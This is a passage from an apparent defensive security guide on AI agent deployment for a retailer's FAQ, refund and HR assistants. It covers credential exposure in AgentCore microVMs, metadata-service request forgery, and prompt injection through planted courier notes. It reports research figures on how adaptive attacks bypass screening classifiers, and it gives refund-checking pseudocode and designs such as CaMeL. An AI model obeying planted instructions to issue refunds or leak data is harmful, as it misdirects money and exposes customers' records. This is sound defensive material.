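The credentials are available inside the microVM by design, and BeyondTrust did not break out of it, so customers cannot expect a patch. BeyondTrust compares this with AWS's ordinary virtual machines, which have supplied credentials the same way for years. Its analysis adds a list of the permissions that lead to the credentials, and administrators need that list to block those routes.

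#### Closing the routes

The first remedy is to deny the command permission across the whole organization, except to a short list of approved roles. On AWS, a service control policy does this, and administrators of individual accounts cannot override it. BeyondTrust's sample policy covers only the permission for one-off commands. In June 2026, AWS added interactive shells, which give the same access under a separate permission, `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommandShell`. The sample policy would not block these shells if copied unchanged, so a company's policy should include both permissions.

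A service control policy restricts the company's own accounts. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* describes a companion policy that applies to resources and can restrict callers from outside the company. AgentCore has supported RCPs since November 2026.

The company should also limit who may assign roles, a right that AWS calls `iam:PassRole`. BeyondTrust attributes most accidental escalation routes to granting this right more widely than the deployment process needs. An administrator can list every role that AgentCore can assume and check who may assign each one. Only the payments team's deployment pipeline should be able to assign the refund assistant's role.

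Code interpreters and browsers do not need a role, and without one, the microVM contains no role credentials to steal. The refund assistant can send the prices to an interpreter without a role and receive the total. If an attacker corrupts the script, the total may be wrong, and the refund function's own limits have to catch the error, but the script cannot open an order record. The runtime and the harness require a role, so narrow permissions are the only protection there.

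### The metadata service without a session token

An attacker can sometimes obtain credentials without running any code. Suppose the FAQ bot has a tool that fetches a web page from any address given in the conversation. A shopper could supply an internal address, and the tool would fetch it from inside the microVM. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

In the first part of its AgentCore study, Unit 42 found that the runtime's metadata service answered simple requests without a session token. AWS's ordinary virtual machines now usually require a caller to obtain a token first, through a type of request that a page-fetching tool normally cannot make. Unit 42 called the lack of this requirement a regression. An ordinary web flaw in an agent could have exposed the agent's role credentials to an outsider. Unit 42 considered the missing token much less important in the code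 interpreter, since anyone running code there can make whatever request is necessary.

Since 14 February 2026, about three months after Unit 42's report, AWS has started all newly deployed agents with only the stricter version. Customers have to change older agents themselves with the `requireMMDSV2` setting, documented in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*. The browser and code interpreter still accept both versions by default, apparently except in AWS accounts that first used these microVMs after that date. Architects should therefore check `requireMMDSV2` on every agent deployed before mid-February 2026.

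The stricter version stops a carelessly written tool from fetching credentials, but it does not stop code running in the microVM. BeyondTrust showed that someone with full control of the managed browser can also meet its requirements. The FAQ bot's tool should refuse internal addresses in any case, because each microVM also runs a small management server that programs inside can contact. AWS warns that unauthorized use of this server can disrupt the session or give shell access within it.

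### The retailer with one project or three

For the retailer's real arrangement on Google Cloud, we assume that all three agents use the project's default service agent, that the refund function and the record systems accept it, and that an attacker controls one agent completely. In the second arrangement, each agent has its own project containing the functions and records it uses, and nobody has granted access between projects.

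| Agent under the attacker's control | Reach with all three in one project | Reach with one project each |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ bot | Product pages, orders, refunds, staff records | Product pages |
| Refund assistant | Product pages, orders, refunds, staff records | Orders, refunds |
| HR assistant | Product pages, orders, refunds, staff records | Staff records |

Dedicated accounts within a single project would also produce the right-hand column, provided that every grant was correct and Google's runtime kept the agents apart. Separate projects limit the damage if either condition fails. If an administrator gives the agency the general Editor role, the mistake exposes one agent instead of three. A shared environment like the one behind Rogue Agent would hold only the FAQ bot, the sole agent in the project.

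The retailer may not want to run three projects straight away. It can decide which agent to move first by counting the editors whose accounts, if stolen, could let an attacker reach refunds or salaries.

| Arrangement | Editors who could reach refunds | Editors who could reach salaries |
|---|---|---|
| All in one project | 15 | 15 |
| HR assistant moved out | 13 | 4 |
| Refund assistant moved out | 5 | 12 |
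| FAQ bot moved out | 7 | 7 |
| One project each | 5 | 4 |

Moving the FAQ bot improves security more overall than moving the HR assistant, because it removes eight editors at once, including the two agency accounts that the retailer does not manage. But the HR assistant has the most sensitive data, so a retailer that cared far more about salaries than refunds could still reasonably move it first.

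The two administrators appear in every count because they can edit everything. Separate projects also don't remove the risk from a web server that may call all three agents, or from a code library that all three load. If the FAQ bot needs to pass refund requests to the refund assistant, somebody has to grant access between the projects, which reopens one path. AWS makes such a grant hard to create by accident. A June 2026 AWS article explains that a request from another account needs permission both in the caller's account and on the resource. AgentCore requires the resource permission on both the runtime and its endpoint.

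Test copies belong in their own project, with invented data and no credentials that work in production. The broad roles that AWS's development tools create can do little harm in an account that holds nothing valuable. The three teams can share a test project if they are careful about what they export from it. An FAQ bot editor with broad rights there could alter the test copy of the refund assistant, and the payments team might then export the altered copy to production. The payments team should build each release from its own reviewed files, not from the test copy.

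### What to require of a managed code environment

An architect should ask for four properties before letting an agent run code on a third-party platform. Rogue Agent depended on the first two being missing.

| Property | What it prevents | How a customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only system files | Code altering the program that handles later requests | Ask the provider in writing |
| An unprivileged user | Code stopping other processes or changing system settings | Have the code print the name of its user |
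| No access to the metadata service | Code taking the agent's credentials | Confirm that the environment has no role, or ask the provider |
| A fresh environment for each session | Changes and data carrying over to the next user | Repeat the random-word check, this time between two sessions |

These properties can partly substitute for one another. According to AWS, AgentCore gives every code interpreter session a new microVM and destroys it afterwards, so altered system files disappear with the session. Read-only system files are essential in an environment that many requests share. Blocked access to the metadata service is the hardest property to replace, because an attacker needs only a moment to take credentials and can keep using them after the environment is gone.

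On AgentCore, the customer is responsible for some of these properties. AWS recommends that customers who supply a container image set it to run as a non-root user, but commands sent through the command feature run as root regardless. Since November 2026, customers can also run agents on Instances with full privileges, and AWS gives each privileged agent its own machine. Anyone allowed to create or update an agent runtime can turn on full privileges, so an environment that passed the assessment can fail it after one edit.

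"Fresh" also needs a precise definition. Microsoft's Foundry hosted agents get a separate virtual machine for each session, but InfoQ reports that the service restores the home directory and stored files when a session resumes. This lets users return to unfinished work, but it can also restore a file that an attacker left behind. The architect should ask which folders survive, for how long, and whether the customer can erase them.

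## Validating what the agent reads and what it asks to do

Isolation can keep a hijacked refund assistant away from staff records, but the assistant still has to look up orders and request refunds. An attacker who gets text in front of the model can try to misuse those two abilities. The retailer can run checks when text arrives, when the model proposes a tool call, and before a reply reaches the shopper. The tool call check deserves the most effort because ordinary code can do it, and the result doesn't depend on how the attack is worded.

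### Why a filter cannot separate instructions from data

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match prompt injection to an older family of weaknesses, which includes database commands hidden in form fields and scripts hidden in web pages. Software can defend against some of these by checking or separating input. A web form can reject an order number that contains letters, and a program can send a database its command and the customer's input separately, so the database never treats the input as part of the command. Despite the resemblance, these defenses don't carry over to prompt injection.

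A language model has no separate inputs for instructions and data. It reads everything the orchestrator assembles, including the courier's note, as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and generates its next words from the whole sequence. Markers can show who supplied each part, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. These measures make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but do not rule it out.

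Wording often doesn't show whether a note can be trusted, either. Suppose a note on the kettle order reads "We promised this customer a full refund." A warehouse colleague may have written it truthfully, or a courier may have invented it to help a friend. A filter that checks only the text cannot tell these cases apart. The retailer needs to know who wrote the note and whether that person is allowed to promise refunds.

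Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem to the one posed by programs that load new code while they run. Browsers do this safely by recording where each script came from and restricting what it may do. Current agents can't reliably do either. Banning agents from following instructions in retrieved text would not help, because they need some of those instructions.

### How far screening holds

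Most screening products are classifiers, small models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. They scan a message or document before it reaches the agent and flag or remove anything suspicious. Other methods leave the text in place but mark the untrusted passages, or repeat the user's request after them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output. Earlier tests had mostly replayed a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that repeatedly revised their attacks based on the results, with plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority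 had reported rates near zero. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

Their search had an advantage against the classifiers because it received each classifier's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker who learns only whether an attempt worked and has six rounds to improve it. It built on AgentDojo, a widely used test in which an agent does office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while some of what it reads contains planted instructions. The table shows how often attacks got past three screens. The first two columns are for an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model.

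| Screen | Standard attack (Ma and colleagues) | Attack adapted in six rounds (Ma and colleagues) | Extensive search with scores (Nasr and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 71% |
| Protect AI's detector | 7.2% | 15.4% | Above 90% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Not tested |

The last column comes from a different set-up, so the rows show the direction of the difference more reliably than its size. The retailer's likely attacker is probably closer to the one in the middle column, since anyone can open a chat repeatedly and see whether a refund arrives. But an attacker who can buy the same screening product may be able to practise against it privately. Nasr and colleagues got past Model Armor, Google's commercial screen, more than 90% of the time.

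Newer models resist the standard attacks much better on their own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with no added defence. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and in none with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the zero does not mean immunity, because attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in large trials. A vendor's screen will look excellent in front of a resistant model even if the screen stops no attacks, so the retailer should ask for scores on the same model with and without the screen, against attacks adapted to it.

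Screens also disrupt legitimate tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by between a quarter and a half, because they removed text the agent needed. Even a far more accurate screen would mostly flag honest shoppers, because attacks are rare. Suppose 2 of the refund assistant's 2,000 daily conversations are attacks, and a screen catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. It would flag about 22 conversations a day, 20 of them honest. The retailer could switch off the refund tool in a flagged conversation and offer the shopper the ordinary returns form, which would be better than ending the conversation.

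Attacks are also harder to block when the user's request leaves more for the agent to decide. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the request named the action and its details, named only the action, or let what the agent read determine the action. Adapted attacks got past PIGuard in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. "Refund the kettle" is therefore a safer request than "sort out whatever is wrong with my order", and the retailer can use buttons to steer shoppers towards specific requests.

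Screening is still worth having. Nasr and colleagues, who broke all the screens they tested, consider them easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. At the retailer, a screen would stop many people who paste in a trick they found online, but it should not be the only safeguard against a courier's note triggering a payment.

### Checking the call the model proposes

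A tool call is much easier to judge than a paragraph of text because it has a name and a few values, which the retailer can check against records it already holds. Four kinds of rule cover most cases.

The simplest rule is to give every value a type. An order number has a fixed format, and an amount is a whole number of pence. Free text should be rare, and the tool shouldn't accept any value the model doesn't need to choose. Refunds go back to the card used for the purchase, so the refund tool needs no destination field where an injected bank account number could be entered.

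The next rule limits values, preferably by checking them against records. A fixed £200 cap on refunds is useful, but limiting a refund to what the customer paid for the item, minus anything already refunded, is much tighter.

An ownership rule checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. It takes the customer number from the verified login or the user-scoped token, never from the model.

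The last kind of rule depends on where a value came from. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) allows a write (any call that changes or sends something) only if its recipient, amount and object appear exactly in the user's own request. It also fixes the list of writes before the agent reads any outside text. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded across 15 open-weight models. Because the match must be exact, CapLite has to ask the user to confirm when a request describes something without naming it, as users often do. For example, a shopper may say "my kettle" when the item number appears only in the order record.

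The retailer can handle this with a small form in the chat window. The web server builds the form from the order record, the shopper taps the item and the amount, and the server stores her choice where the model can't change it.

#### A refund policy

The policy below runs inside the refund function, outside the model and the agent's configuration. Amounts are in pence.

```
check_refund(call, session):
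    customer = session.verified_customer     # from the login, never from the model
    if customer is missing:                                  deny
    if call has any field except order, item, amount:        deny
    if call.amount is not a whole number above 0:            deny

    order = find_order(call.order)
    if order is missing or order.customer != customer:       deny
    item = find_item(order, call.item)
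    if item is missing:                                      deny
    if call.amount > item.paid - item.refunded:              deny

    if (call.order, call.item, call.amount)
           != session.choice_on_form:                        deny
    if order.refunded + call.amount > 20000:                 hold for staff

    pay call.amount to order.original_card
```

In a legitimate request, the shopper logs in, says her kettle arrived broken and taps "kettle, £35" on the form. The model proposes a refund of 3,500 pence for that item. The order is hers, she paid £35 and has had no refund, and the proposed refund matches what she selected. The total is also under £200, so the function pays £35 to her card.

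Now suppose the courier's note contains planted text and the model follows it completely. What happens next depends on what the attacker wanted.

| Call the model proposes after reading the note | Why the function refuses |
|---|---|
| £35 to a bank account given in the note | The tool accepts no destination |
| £190 for the kettle | She paid £35 for it |
| £35 for a kettle on a stranger's order | The order is not hers |
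| £28 for the toaster on her own order | She chose the kettle on the form |

The refusals do not depend on anyone recognising the attack. They also work if the shopper is the attacker and types the instruction herself.

The £200 test uses the total refunded on the order, because otherwise two refunds of £150 would both avoid review. The function also has to reserve the refund amount while it checks, or two identical calls sent at the same moment could both pass before either appears in the record.

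The policy can't verify that the kettle is broken. It also doesn't stop planted text from making the assistant refuse a legitimate refund request, which wastes the shopper's time but moves no money.

#### Who writes the rules and where they run

Some systems let the agent's own model write the rules for each request. Progent, a research system, has the model list the permitted calls and then enforces the list in code. Xu and colleagues found that this let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models they tested, most of them small. Larger models in the same family did worse because they followed injected instructions more often and their rules did not make up for it. Progent did better in other tests. It let through 24 of 629 attacks in a comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026). Generated rules make some sense for a general assistant whose tasks nobody can predict, but the retailer's refund rules are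 the same for every shopper, so people can write them once and test them.

On Dialogflow CX, the retailer can bind the customer number to a session parameter, as the first section described. This controls where the customer number comes from but doesn't limit amounts, so the other rules belong in the refund function. On AWS, AgentCore's managed Policy feature, introduced as a preview in December 2025, checks each call passing through AgentCore Gateway against rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language, before the call reaches the tool. A gateway suits rules about who may call which tool and with what range of values. It doesn't hold the order records, so the ownership and balance checks would stay in the function. The function should also refuse callers that bypass the gateway.

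### Designs that limit what planted text can influence

Checks on calls work best when few calls depend on untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

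| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the list does not cover |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Changing course after reading; planted text can still alter values in a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not split up this way |
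| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | Simplicity, and tasks that are hard to plan unseen |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Control over content, since planted text can still change the body of an email |
| Context minimisation | The system discards the user's message once it has become a query | Replies that respond to how the user put the question |

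They assess the patterns by reasoning through ten case studies and report no attack rates. One case is a furniture retailer's service chatbot, for which they suggest the action selector and context minimisation. They treat the shopper's own message as the main danger because they assume the bot does not search product reviews. The FAQ bot in this guide does search reviews, so its retailer would have to exclude them from the search or use a stricter pattern such as map-reduce. In that pattern, a separate model call would process each review and return only a rating or a topic from a fixed list.

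The refund assistant can use the action selector for payments with little loss of usefulness. The model's only payment action would be to open the refund form, and code would do the rest. Explaining a late delivery is harder to fit into the pattern because the model has to read the courier's note, but it can do that without a payment tool.

#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns. In a refund, it would work as follows:

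1. A planning model reads the shopper's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside text, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. Where the program needs something from a courier's note, a second model with no tools reads the note and returns a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and what it depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those records with policies that people have written.

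The note can't add a step to the program, because it never reaches the planning model, but it can still corrupt a value. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a smart lock. The owner asked CaMeL to let in his daughter, whose ID was in a recent message, but text planted in that message substituted another person's ID. CaMeL followed its plan correctly and admitted the wrong person. The fixed plan doesn't protect against this, so somebody has to write a policy for the value, like the rule that ties a refund to the shopper's choice on the form.

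CaMeL's security results are strong, but it completes fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while Progent completed 59. Xu and colleagues recorded 20 successful attacks on CaMeL in 13,935 attempts, compared with 2,322 against an undefended agent. CaMeL also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.4% to 24.9% and used more than three times as many tokens. They tested mostly small models, which often fail to write a program that runs. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much slower than filters.

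CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are better. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks shared among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Data policies, which these runs did not use, would probably lower it further. The team also had to document exactly what every tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any output.

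The same experiments exposed a weakness that matters if the FAQ bot passes requests to the refund assistant. Even when each agent runs CaMeL correctly, planted text becomes trusted if one agent includes it in a message to another, because the receiving agent treats that message as its user's request. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the multi-agent test worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner cannot read. None of the attacks in their test then succeeded. The retailer can apply the same idea without CaMeL by having the FAQ bot send an order number and a request type in fixed fields, never a summary of the conversation.

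#### SEAGENT

SEAGENT, which Ji and colleagues propose in the same paper, tracks the flow of information while leaving how the agent works mostly unchanged. People label each tool, agent and document store, starting from drafts by a language model. A tool's labels show, for example, whether its results are trusted or unfiltered and how sensitive its action is. As the agent works, SEAGENT builds a graph of which source fed which call and checks it against written rules. One rule denies any moderately or highly sensitive write that follows unfiltered text from outside.

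Ji and colleagues found that no attack succeeded against SEAGENT in two sets of injection tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. They measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks using tools such as calendars and health records. SEAGENT got 68.29% of tool calls right on average, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. In a simplified version of the same tasks, SEAGENT wrongly blocked about 5% of those that needed three or more tools and none of those that needed fewer.

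These usefulness figures may make the rules look better than they are, because they come from tasks other than the ones under attack. Ji and colleagues switched the rules off in their multi-agent usefulness tests. With the rules on, the retailer's agent would be denied every refund that followed an order lookup if the retailer labelled the lookup as an unfiltered outside source because of the courier notes.

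The remedy is to split the lookup tool into one that returns only structured fields written by the retailer's own systems, such as items, prices and dates, and another that returns the notes. The agent could then proceed to a refund in any conversation where it had not read the notes. In the other conversations, SEAGENT can ask the user before acting, though the retailer would want someone other than the shopper to answer if the shopper might be the attacker. Splitting the lookup is worthwhile whichever system the retailer uses, because it keeps outside text out of most refund conversations.

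SEAGENT has two limits. It allows any call that no rule matches, so the agent can use any tool the architect forgot to write a rule for. Its labels also don't change while the agent runs, so a document store labeled "trusted" keeps that label after someone uploads a malicious file.

### Checking the reply

A policy on tool calls does not restrict what the agent says. One AgentDojo attack only tries to insert a sentence into the agent's final answer, and Xu and colleagues state that CapLite offers no defence against it. At the retailer, such a sentence could tell a shopper to phone a fake support number or type her password into the chat.

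The model's reply is also input to the shopper's browser. Singh and colleagues link careless handling of model output to a known web weakness, the failure to encode text before passing it on. The web server should treat the reply as untrusted and encode it so that the browser displays it as plain text and runs none of it as a script. Links and images need their own rules because they can leak data.

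The server, not the model, should write any statement of fact about money. If the refund function has paid £35, the server can insert a fixed sentence with the amount from the function's result. If the function rejected the refund, the shopper sees the rejection, even when planted text has caused the model to announce a payment.

For everything else, the retailer has to judge text again, with the same weaknesses as screening incoming messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a classifier that decides whether a chat is on topic gives one answer for the whole message, so a shopper can slip in an unrelated request beside a genuine one. They also suggest removing the shopper's message before the model writes up the result of a query, so that its wording can't influence the answer. A few exact rules are more dependable than a general judgement of tone. For example, the server can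 block any reply that asks for a password or card number, or that contains someone else's order number.

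## Human approval of changes and actions

The refund function already holds refunds above £200 for staff to approve. The retailer also needs people to approve changes to the agents themselves. Companies often confuse the two approvals, but staff who check every large refund won't notice that an editor has pointed a webhook at an outside server, and reviewing every edit won't show them whether a shopper's kettle is really broken.

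### From draft to release

Suppose a developer in the payments team wants the refund assistant to offer replacements as well as refunds. She rewrites part of the playbook and adds a tool that orders a new item. Bad wording in the playbook might confuse shoppers, but the tool lets the agent place orders, and it comes with a new address for the agent to call and an account to use for the call.

Google Cloud's *Git export/restore* describes how to make such a change without editing the production agent. Each developer copies the production Dialogflow CX agent, edits and tests the copy, and pushes it to a separate Git branch. Another person reviews the merge request, then restores the production agent from the approved branch.

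| Step | At the retailer | Dialogflow CX | AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The developer edits a copy in the test project | Agent export | A runtime in a test account |
| Propose | She asks to merge her branch | Git integration | The customer's own code repository |
| Review | A colleague reads the differences | Git comparison, change history | Git comparison |
| Test | The team runs sample conversations | Test cases | Batch evaluation |
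| Release | Someone other than the author publishes a fixed version | Version and environment | Version and named endpoint |
| Watch | A nightly job looks for unapproved differences | Agent export, compared with Git | Lists of versions and endpoints |

The reviewer needs a readable comparison of the old and new versions. Dialogflow's side-by-side comparison covers flows, where a builder sets out the steps of a conversation, but not playbooks. Google Cloud's *Change history* describes a second view that records who changed what and when, and marks the differences. The retailer should check in its test project whether this view includes the full text of a code block. If it doesn't, the reviewer will have to use the Git comparison.

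A script can put the dangerous parts of each merge request (code, tool addresses, authentication settings and safeguards) at the top. The retailer can then require a second approval for those parts from someone who reads Python. This is easy to set up in CX Agent Studio because an exported agent keeps its instructions and each tool's Python in separate files, as Google Cloud's *Team Collaboration* shows. The guide also provides a command that creates a temporary agent for each proposed change, tests it and gives the reviewer the results.

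Reading the differences between versions is not enough to approve a change. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius) points out that a new instruction can affect which tools the agent chooses in ways that are not obvious from the text. One successful test is also weak evidence that a change is safe, because the model's output varies. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a single test will miss it 95% of the time, and 50 independent tests will all miss it about 8% of the time.

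#### Separating author and approver

Google's separate role for environments covers releases, because an environment determines which version customers reach. Google Cloud lists no ready-made role for playbook editors, so the retailer would have to build a custom one. Someone who holds both roles could still release their own work, so the Git service has to require another person's approval before a merge.

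With this arrangement, only the release pipeline and the two administrators need edit permission in production, instead of all 15 editors. An attacker with the stolen agency password could still propose a change to the FAQ bot, but an employee of the retailer would have to approve it. The pipeline's account becomes a more attractive target. *Team Collaboration* recommends a separate account for each stage, so that a stolen testing credential does not give access to production.

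Even people with read-only Dialogflow roles can push to a connected Git repository, and each push replaces all the files there. Google Cloud advises companies that want to prevent this to use a read-only Git token, which is all the production agent needs. The service agent must be able to read the token, and the retailer's three agents share that service agent, which is another reason not to store a token with write access.

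Imports and restores need the same review as edits. The agency should submit a playbook as a merge request rather than as a file that an administrator loads directly. Restoring a backup overwrites the whole agent, according to Google Cloud's *Agent backup*, so it amounts to a release. Emergency rollbacks need a faster approval process, which the retailer should agree on in advance.

### Keeping production on the approved version

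A saved version on either platform is immutable, but production traffic doesn't necessarily use it. A Dialogflow request that doesn't specify an environment goes to the default one, which serves the current draft. If the retailer's web server omits the environment, shoppers talk to whatever a developer last saved, whether or not it was reviewed. AgentCore's DEFAULT endpoint has a similar problem because it moves to the newest version after every update. AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints* explains that a named endpoint stays on its version until someone moves it to another. The retailer should specify the production environment or endpoint in every request, and the people who write changes should not have permission to switch it to a different version.

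Pinning a version also leaves some parts free to change. A Dialogflow playbook version contains the playbook and its examples, but tools have their own versions, so a release has to pin both. Neither version includes the refund function. On AWS's managed harness, a version records the model, instructions, tools, memory and limits. However, AWS warned in November 2026 that its managed defaults "can evolve", and it tells customers who need fixed behaviour to set the model and instructions explicitly and list each tool.

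Drift is any difference between the live agent and the approved one. It often starts with a quick fix in the production console. *Team Collaboration* suggests downloading the live agent into a scratch folder and comparing it with Git, then either adding the change to Git or overwriting it. The retailer can run this comparison automatically every night, using a read-only account, and send the result to someone who doesn't edit the agent. The job should also compare the function behind each tool. The job would not have detected the program replaced in Rogue Agent, which was outside the agent's configuration.

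The guide's release procedure downloads the agent from the testing stage and pushes that copy to the next one, so it would also carry over any unreviewed console edit made in testing. The retailer should release the reviewed files from Git instead.

Dialogflow also has an agent lock setting that prevents edits to an agent. Locking the production agent between releases would stop casual fixes, though the retailer should test who can remove the lock.

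### Choosing which actions need approval

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes some actions on its own, notifies staff when it takes others, and waits for approval before taking the rest. The retailer can judge impact more easily if it considers the value of a single action separately from the number of people it affects.

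The agent may act alone if staff can undo the action before it does harm. If they can't, a person approves the action first when its value or reach is high. If neither is high, the agent acts after the automatic checks, and staff see a record afterwards.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Value | Reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a day's leave | Yes | Low | One employee | Agent acts alone |
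| Refund £35 | Rarely, once paid | Low | One order | Agent acts after checks, and staff get a daily list |
| Refund £450 | Rarely, once paid | High | One order | Staff approve first |
| Email every customer with a late order | No | Low per message | Thousands | Staff approve first |

None of the retailer's agents can send such an email today, but the rule would already cover a tool for sending one if someone added it. The rule doesn't apply to lookups because they change nothing, so access controls govern them instead.

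Aurelius and Vitruvius recommend that business owners, not developers, decide what an agent may do alone. At the retailer, the finance manager should therefore set the £200 limit. AWS suggests enforcing the tiers through AgentCore's gateway policies.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, gives a quick way to find agents that need supervision. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

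- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta adapted the idea from a rule for Google's Chromium browser project and from the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". The trifecta is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, so it covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (simonw, 2025) welcomed Meta's version because it also covers changes of state, which can cause other harms, such as an unwanted refund.

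| Agent | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ bot | Yes: reviews and public questions | No, if its account can only search products | No, apart from its replies | May act alone |
| Refund assistant | Yes: shoppers' messages and courier notes | Yes: orders and payments | Yes: refunds | Needs supervision |
| HR assistant | Yes: uploaded sick notes | Yes: salaries and absences | Yes: leave bookings | Needs supervision, or a change of design |

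The HR assistant can lose property A if the retailer prevents it from reading the sick notes. It would then read only company policies and the employee's own messages. The retailer can treat those messages as trustworthy for this purpose only if delegated access limits the assistant to that employee's records.

The refund assistant needs all three properties to be useful. For small refunds, the coded checks and the shopper's choice on the form can serve as the reliable validation that Meta accepts. Refunds above £200 go to staff as well. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session if this breaks the path from untrusted input to harmful action, so the retailer could withdraw the refund tool once the assistant has read a courier's note.

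#### Objections to the rule

An agent with only A and C can still do damage. For example, a hijacked bot with no access to private data could deface the retailer's product pages. Meta's definition of B partly covers this case, because it includes sensitive systems as well as private data, and an architect could reasonably count public product pages as sensitive. But another architect could disagree and classify the same bot differently.

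Memory is another difficulty, because Meta applies the rule to a single session and doesn't say whether an agent's own memory counts as state. An agent could store planted text in one session and act on it in another, even though each session formally satisfies the rule. It is safest to treat writing to lasting memory as C, and to treat anything stored after the agent read untrusted text as A when a later session loads it.

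The rule is also coarse, because access to one shopper's order and access to the whole customer database both count as B. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it, so the retailer would still need accounts with narrow permissions, even for an agent that satisfies the rule.

The most practical objection to the rule is that many useful agents need all three properties. For those agents, the rule only requires the company to ask a person, who may approve without looking. Meta concedes that users may blindly confirm a warning and that human approval suits some background tasks poorly. The rule still helps identify the agents that need attention, but it doesn't make the approval effective.

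### Whom to ask

Since May 2026, tools connected to AgentCore's gateway have been able to ask the end user a question before finishing. In AWS's example, the tool asks the user to confirm a refund. Like the refund form, this confirmation protects the shopper from text planted in a courier's note.

Asking the shopper to confirm offers no protection when she is lying about the kettle, because she will confirm a refund she wants. The same weakness appeared in BodySnatcher, where an agent accepted confirmation from an attacker impersonating an administrator. A user can say whether she asked for an action, but the company has to check its records or ask its staff to establish whether she is entitled to it. Staff therefore have to approve some actions on a public chatbot.

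Several products for internal help desks send approvals to staff, with different limits:

- ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a supervised mode, set for each tool, that requires a person's approval before sensitive actions. A "Supervised by" field identifies the responsible user, according to ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows*. An administrator should make sure that this isn't the person who benefits.
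- In Jira Service Management, an administrator chooses for each type of request whether the agent acts alone or asks the team, according to Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver*.
- Microsoft's *Run modes* covers an agent that maintains cloud systems. Its review mode asks an administrator to approve changes to Azure infrastructure, but the agent can still send emails and post to Teams without approval unless the customer adds separate rules.

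An architect should ask for a list of the actions that a supervised mode covers, because its name doesn't show where it stops.

### What a sound approval contains

When the refund function holds a request, it should save the exact order, item, amount and card. The staff screen should show those values from the order and payment records, alongside the customer's recent refunds. AWS recommends also giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history. Any text that misled the agent may also have shaped its reasoning, so if the retailer includes the reasoning, the screen should label it unverified and place it below the facts from the records.

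The code below continues the refund policy from the previous section.

```
decide(request, staff, answer):
    if staff is not logged in as a refund approver:          deny
    if staff is the customer on the order:                   deny
    if request.status != "waiting":                          deny
    if now > request.created + 72 hours:                     deny
    if answer != "approve":              mark refused and    deny

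    mark request as used
    repeat the ownership and balance checks on the saved values
    if any check fails or gives no answer:                   deny
    pay request.amount to request.card
```

The approval covers one payment with fixed values. If the shopper asks for a different item or amount, the function creates a new request. The function has to repeat the checks because a colleague may have refunded her by telephone while the request was waiting. It also has to check and mark the status in a single step, in case two approvers click at once.

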